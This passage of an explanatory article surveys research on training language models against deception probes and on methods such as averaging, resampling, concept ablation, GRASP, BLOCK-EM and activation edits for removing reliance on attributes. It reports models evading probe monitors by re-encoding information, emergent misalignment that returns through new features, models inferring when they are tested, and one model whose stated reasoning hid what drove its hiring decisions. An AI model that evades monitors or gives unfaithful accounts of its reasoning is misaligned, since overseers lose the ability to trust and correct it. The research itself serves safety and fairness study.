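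Fel and colleagues accept that models get around probes but argue that they do so in regular ways. A refitted linear probe can find information that has moved to a new direction, and a nonlinear probe can find information that is now encoded nonlinearly. They add that ordinary training already puts pressure on monitoring, for instance when developers adjust rewards after noticing a hack. They don't claim to have found every way around a probe, and they leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and training runs.

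Cundy and Gleave think it is generally unwise to optimize against a monitor. But they expect developers to do it anyway because it saves money, so they want to know when it works.

The two sides disagree more about what developers can check after training than about the results. The experiments support Mowshowitz's concern about evidence, because training against a probe can make its score uninformative, but they also show that behaviour can improve. Researchers could detect the improvement because they had another measure of behaviour, such as hidden tests, a record of opened files or facts stated in the conversation. They also had labelled examples for fitting new probes. The case against training on the probe is strongest for kinds of deception that developers can't yet recognize, because they would have neither another measure nor labelled examples.

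Probes kept out of training as a precaution may not stay independent of it. When Fel and colleagues applied the loss penalty at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, even though the penalty used no probes at those other layers.

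## Which methods change what a model uses, where a penalty does not?

A model trained under a decorrelation penalty can still infer the attribute from proxies in its input, and doing so still helps it predict the labels. Some methods change what a model uses by removing one of these two conditions. Developers can account for the attribute during training, or change the data, so that inferring the attribute no longer helps. They can also edit the model's internal states so that it can't infer the attribute, but if training continues while the attribute still helps predict the labels, the model may learn another way to infer it.

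### Fit with the attribute, then average it out

One method gives the model the attribute it should not use. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed it in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a benefit. They tested it on data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers, and report that it can remove proxy effects with less loss of accuracy than banning contentious variables.

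An invented example shows how it works. An employer has managers' past ratings of job applicants, Y, and wants to predict them from skill, S, and hobbies, P:

Y = S + 2A

P = A + δ, where Var(δ) = 0.25

A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. The managers favoured one group by four points. S, A and δ are independent of each other and have mean zero.

If the employer leaves A out, the best linear model gives hobbies a weight of Cov(P, Y)/Var(P) = 2/1.25 = 1.6, so it learns the managers' favouritism through the proxy. If the employer includes A, the best weights are 1 on skill, 2 on A and 0 on hobbies, because hobbies add nothing once the model has A. The employer then sets everyone's A to its mean, 0, which leaves Ŷ = S.

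A decorrelation penalty would also give Ŷ = S here, because skill doesn't correlate with the group. The two methods give different results when skill does correlate with the group. In the right half of the table, S = A + ε with Var(ε) = 1, as in the earlier hiring example.

| Method | Skill, groups equally skilled | Hobbies, groups equally skilled | Skill, groups differ | Hobbies, groups differ |
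|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave A out | 1 | 1.6 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Require Cov(Ŷ, A) = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Fit with A, then average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging gives skill its own weight and hobbies none in both cases. When the groups differ in skill, the averaged model's predictions still correlate with A, so they fail demographic parity. The model fits the old ratings less well because it no longer reproduces the favouritism. With equally skilled groups, its mean squared error is 4, compared with 0.8 when the employer leaves A out.

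Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give a formula that works with any model. Let μ(x, a) be the best prediction for someone with features x in group a. A model that never receives A predicts

Σ μ(x, a) · P(a | x)

where the sum runs over the groups. The factor P(a | x) is a guess of the person's group from their features, and it is how proxies affect the price. Lindholm and colleagues replace it with the group's share of all customers:

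Σ μ(x, a) · P(a)

They illustrate the change with invented health insurance data, in which women make more claims than men and most smokers are women. The figures are claims per unit of insurance.

| | Women | Men | Price without gender | Averaged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The price without gender is 0.053 higher for smokers than for non-smokers. Averaging over gender cuts the difference to 0.016, so about 70 percent of the surcharge came from smoking serving as a proxy for being a woman. The insurer would then collect enough to cover only 110.8 of the 112 claims customers made. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by weighting women at 48.3 percent in the average instead of their actual share of 44.8 percent.

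### What averaging requires

Developers need to know A for the people in the training data, though not for new customers. But insurers often don't record characteristics such as ethnicity. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem with a network that also learns to predict the missing values. On synthetic data, the network clearly outperformed one trained only on customers with complete records.

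The data must also contain people from every group with each kind of feature. If one category of education is "girls' college degree", the insurer can't estimate what a man with that degree would cost, and has to drop the category or guess. A very accurate proxy causes a similar problem. If Y = A and P is an exact copy of A, ridge regression splits the weight evenly between them, and averaging out A leaves Ŷ = 0.5P. A neural network might split its reliance the same way.

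The main advantage of averaging over deleting proxies is that it doesn't require a list of them. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, argue that such a list would include nearly all the inputs to the algorithms that American courts use, because they correlate with race. They fitted models with race as an input, then made predictions without using each defendant's race. On data from New York City, substantially fewer Black defendants would have been detained before trial under this method or a related one than under commonly used algorithms.

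Developers have to choose between this goal and demographic parity. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) describe an insurer whose expected claims depend only on a feature X₁, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute. A price equal to X₁ therefore fails parity, although it doesn't use the attribute. They write that under parity this insurer could only charge everyone the same. But it could also use a second feature, X₂, which doesn't affect expected claims and has a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute. The price X₁ − X₂/9 is independent of the attribute, so the insurer could achieve parity by starting to use a proxy, as the penalized hiring models did.

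All of these studies predict a number or a risk from a table of recorded features. Language models are harder because they can infer from the prompt whether they are being tested. Developers could label each training example as a test or not and set the label to a constant value later, but the model might still rely on its own inference. Inoculation prompting works similarly. Developers explicitly request the unwanted behaviour in the fine-tuning prompts, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general, and then leave the request out afterwards.

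### Change the data so that the attribute doesn't help

Developers can instead change the training data until inferring the attribute no longer helps the model predict the label. They often resample the data so that each label is equally common in every group. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, resampling made predictions on tweets much fairer, although probes could detect the attribute as accurately as before.

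Equalizing base rates won't stop a model from using an attribute that still improves its predictions once it has the other features. Suppose an employer hired men with skill scores above 50 and women with scores above 70. Developers can resample the records until half of each group has the label "hired". But men who scored 60 will still be labeled "hired" and women who scored 60 will still be labeled "rejected", so gender will still improve the predictions.

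Paired inputs add a copy of each example with a different value of A and the same label. How well this works depends on what else the copy changes. In the invented example with managers' ratings, a copy that changes only A teaches the model to ignore A, but hobbies keep their weight of 1.6, just as they would if A were deleted. If the copy also changes the hobbies to fit the other group, their covariance with the rating is 2 in the originals and −2 in the copies, so their weight falls to zero.

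Even then, the labels contain the favouritism. If the groups differ in skill and the copies leave skill unchanged, the model gives skill a weight of 2 instead of 1, because skill is the only remaining sign of the favoured group. Averaging avoids this error. Developers who use paired inputs therefore need to know all the proxies, and to correct the labels if they are biased.

Finding the proxies in a real CV is difficult. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on CVs without names or other obvious identifiers. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies and activities, and their hiring decisions differed between groups.

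Developers can also change too much when they edit an example to make a pair. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes testing models on pairs of CVs meant to differ in one respect. The edits meant to vary the prestige of a candidate's school swapped Ivy League universities for community colleges, which also changed the level of the degree. The edits meant to vary age added jobs from twenty years ago or shortened the career to three years, which also changed the candidate's experience. The researchers discarded both sets of pairs. A model trained to treat such pairs alike would learn to ignore real qualifications.

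Newer training has changed how language models respond to race, but not always by making them ignore it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent paired applications to fourteen models. OpenAI's models favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.6 points in 2024, and the gap had disappeared by 2026. According to *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), the models it tested favour female and Black candidates and penalize disabled ones, and alignment training shifts their internal representations in the same directions.

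Consistency training is the counterpart of paired inputs for signs that a model is being tested, and it also needs a complete list of cues. Changing the training data in a different way has prevented a broader form of misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the examples presented the same insecure code as educational.

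*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a spurious correlation. Every example in the original data combined the task with the persona of someone hiding malicious intent, so the model learned both. The new framing removed the reason to learn the persona. Developers could reframe the data only because they knew what was wrong with it, and emergent misalignment had come as a surprise.

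### Block a direction while the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) left the data alone and blocked the persona inside the model. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning or CAFT, deletes a chosen direction v from the representation h throughout fine-tuning:

h ← h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. The model can't lower its training loss by strengthening this direction, so it has to learn the task in another way. Developers stop deleting the direction once training ends. They must recognize the unwanted concept among many candidate directions, which come either from sparse-autoencoder features or from principal components, the directions along which a set of representations varies most.

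Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared CAFT with their own method, GRASP, which doesn't require anyone to identify the concept:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. In each part of the network that training changed, find the single pattern that accounts for most of the change in the weights.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At each step, remove that pattern from the gradient.

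GRASP only prevents training from adding new reliance on the concept. The concept stays in the representation, so the model can still use whatever it had already learned about it. The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model. The model was meant to keep writing insecure code, as trained, without becoming misaligned elsewhere.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on the task |
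|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse-autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient method, labelled direction, one pass | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient method, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT reduced misalignment by 40 to 88 percent, depending on how Casademunt and colleagues chose the directions, and lowered the task score by 7 to 9 points. These percentages exclude incoherent answers, which matter a great deal here. With them included, the figure for ordinary fine-tuning is 59.1 percent.

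The two rows for a labelled direction show how a block can fail. In this version, the researchers found a direction by comparing misaligned and aligned answers, then removed it from the gradients. Misalignment almost disappeared after one pass through the data but returned after the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model encoding the persona in new directions.

GRASP avoided this problem in the insecure code experiment, but it depends on the unwanted concept dominating the change in the weights. That is plausible when every training example has the same persona and the task is varied. GRASP was less effective on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70 percent of which leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning on these posts raised the share of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 34 to 47 percent, while GRASP raised it to 40 percent.

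Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, studied the return of misalignment in more detail. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give bad advice on subjects such as finance and health. To choose what to block, they looked for sparse-autoencoder features that made the original model misaligned when they strengthened them and made the fine-tuned model better when they weakened them. They kept 20. For a feature associated with misalignment, the added loss was

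λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature.

Features found with financial advice also worked in the other areas. Averaged over six of those areas, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by 4 percent. The penalty gave a better trade-off than inoculation prompting, steering or a KL penalty. The choice of features mattered, because penalizing random ones did not achieve the same reduction.

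These results came from one pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran three checks to find out how:

- They penalized features at layer 20, so later layers could have worked around the block. But misalignment also returned when they froze those layers.
- Copying the original model's state at layer 20 into the retrained model as it wrote each token eliminated the misalignment. The signal therefore already existed at that layer.
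- A new search found other features at layer 20 that could produce misalignment. Blocking these as well kept misalignment lower during long training.

The model had apparently moved the signal to features that the penalty did not cover. The data still rewarded the persona, so training still favored other ways of producing it. Emergent misalignment is closer to deception than hiring bias is, since the insecure code has flaws that the user isn't told about. But both papers measured misaligned answers in general, not whether the model lied or behaved differently in tests.

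### Edit the representation while the model runs

A model can't adapt to an edit that developers make only after training. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used such an edit to reduce race and gender bias in language models' hiring decisions. They gave the models CVs that differed only in details such as the candidate's name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

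The instructions worked in simple prompts, where the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was at most about 2 percentage points in four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose to between 6 and 9 points.

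Asking for reasoning removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that neither asking for an explanation nor adding a statement in favour of diversity reliably reduced gender bias.

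The edit works in three steps at every layer:

1. Average the model's representations for each group, using a separate set of invented decision problems.
2. Take the difference between the averages, adjust it for how much each number in the representation normally varies, and scale it to length 1. Call the result u.
3. While the model runs, replace each representation h with h − (h · u − b)u, where b is halfway between the two groups' average values along u.

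If men average 3 along u and women average −1, the midpoint b is 1, and the edit gives every representation a value of 1. This removes all variation along u, whereas LEACE equalizes only the groups' averages. The choice of midpoint matters because setting the value to zero instead left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

With the edit, the gap was typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small and Gemma-2 27B, by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B, and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

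The edit also worked on a proxy that the researchers had not used to find u. They removed the candidates' names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit nearly eliminated the difference in interview rates. Developers therefore don't need to list every proxy if the model turns all of them into the same internal signal. However, the difference in interview rates is an average, so it could miss effects that cancel out.

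Developers need to edit the right part of a model's representation, and the part they find on one task may not work on another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for the part that encodes race when a model makes university admissions decisions, then edited it when the model made hiring decisions. This reduced a bias score by 63 percent in a Gemma model but had little effect in Llama 3.2. They conclude that developers will probably have to tailor the edit to each kind of decision.

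Finding the direction usually requires examples whose group is known. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) instead used text from people's online profiles. The gap between groups fell in some tests and rose in others.

Karvonen and Marks tested only hiring, which suits this kind of edit because they could give a model the same CV under two different names, and a fair decision doesn't require the candidate's race. Deception is a harder target, because developers can't be sure which prompts a model recognizes as tests, and a model can't be honest without information about what is false.
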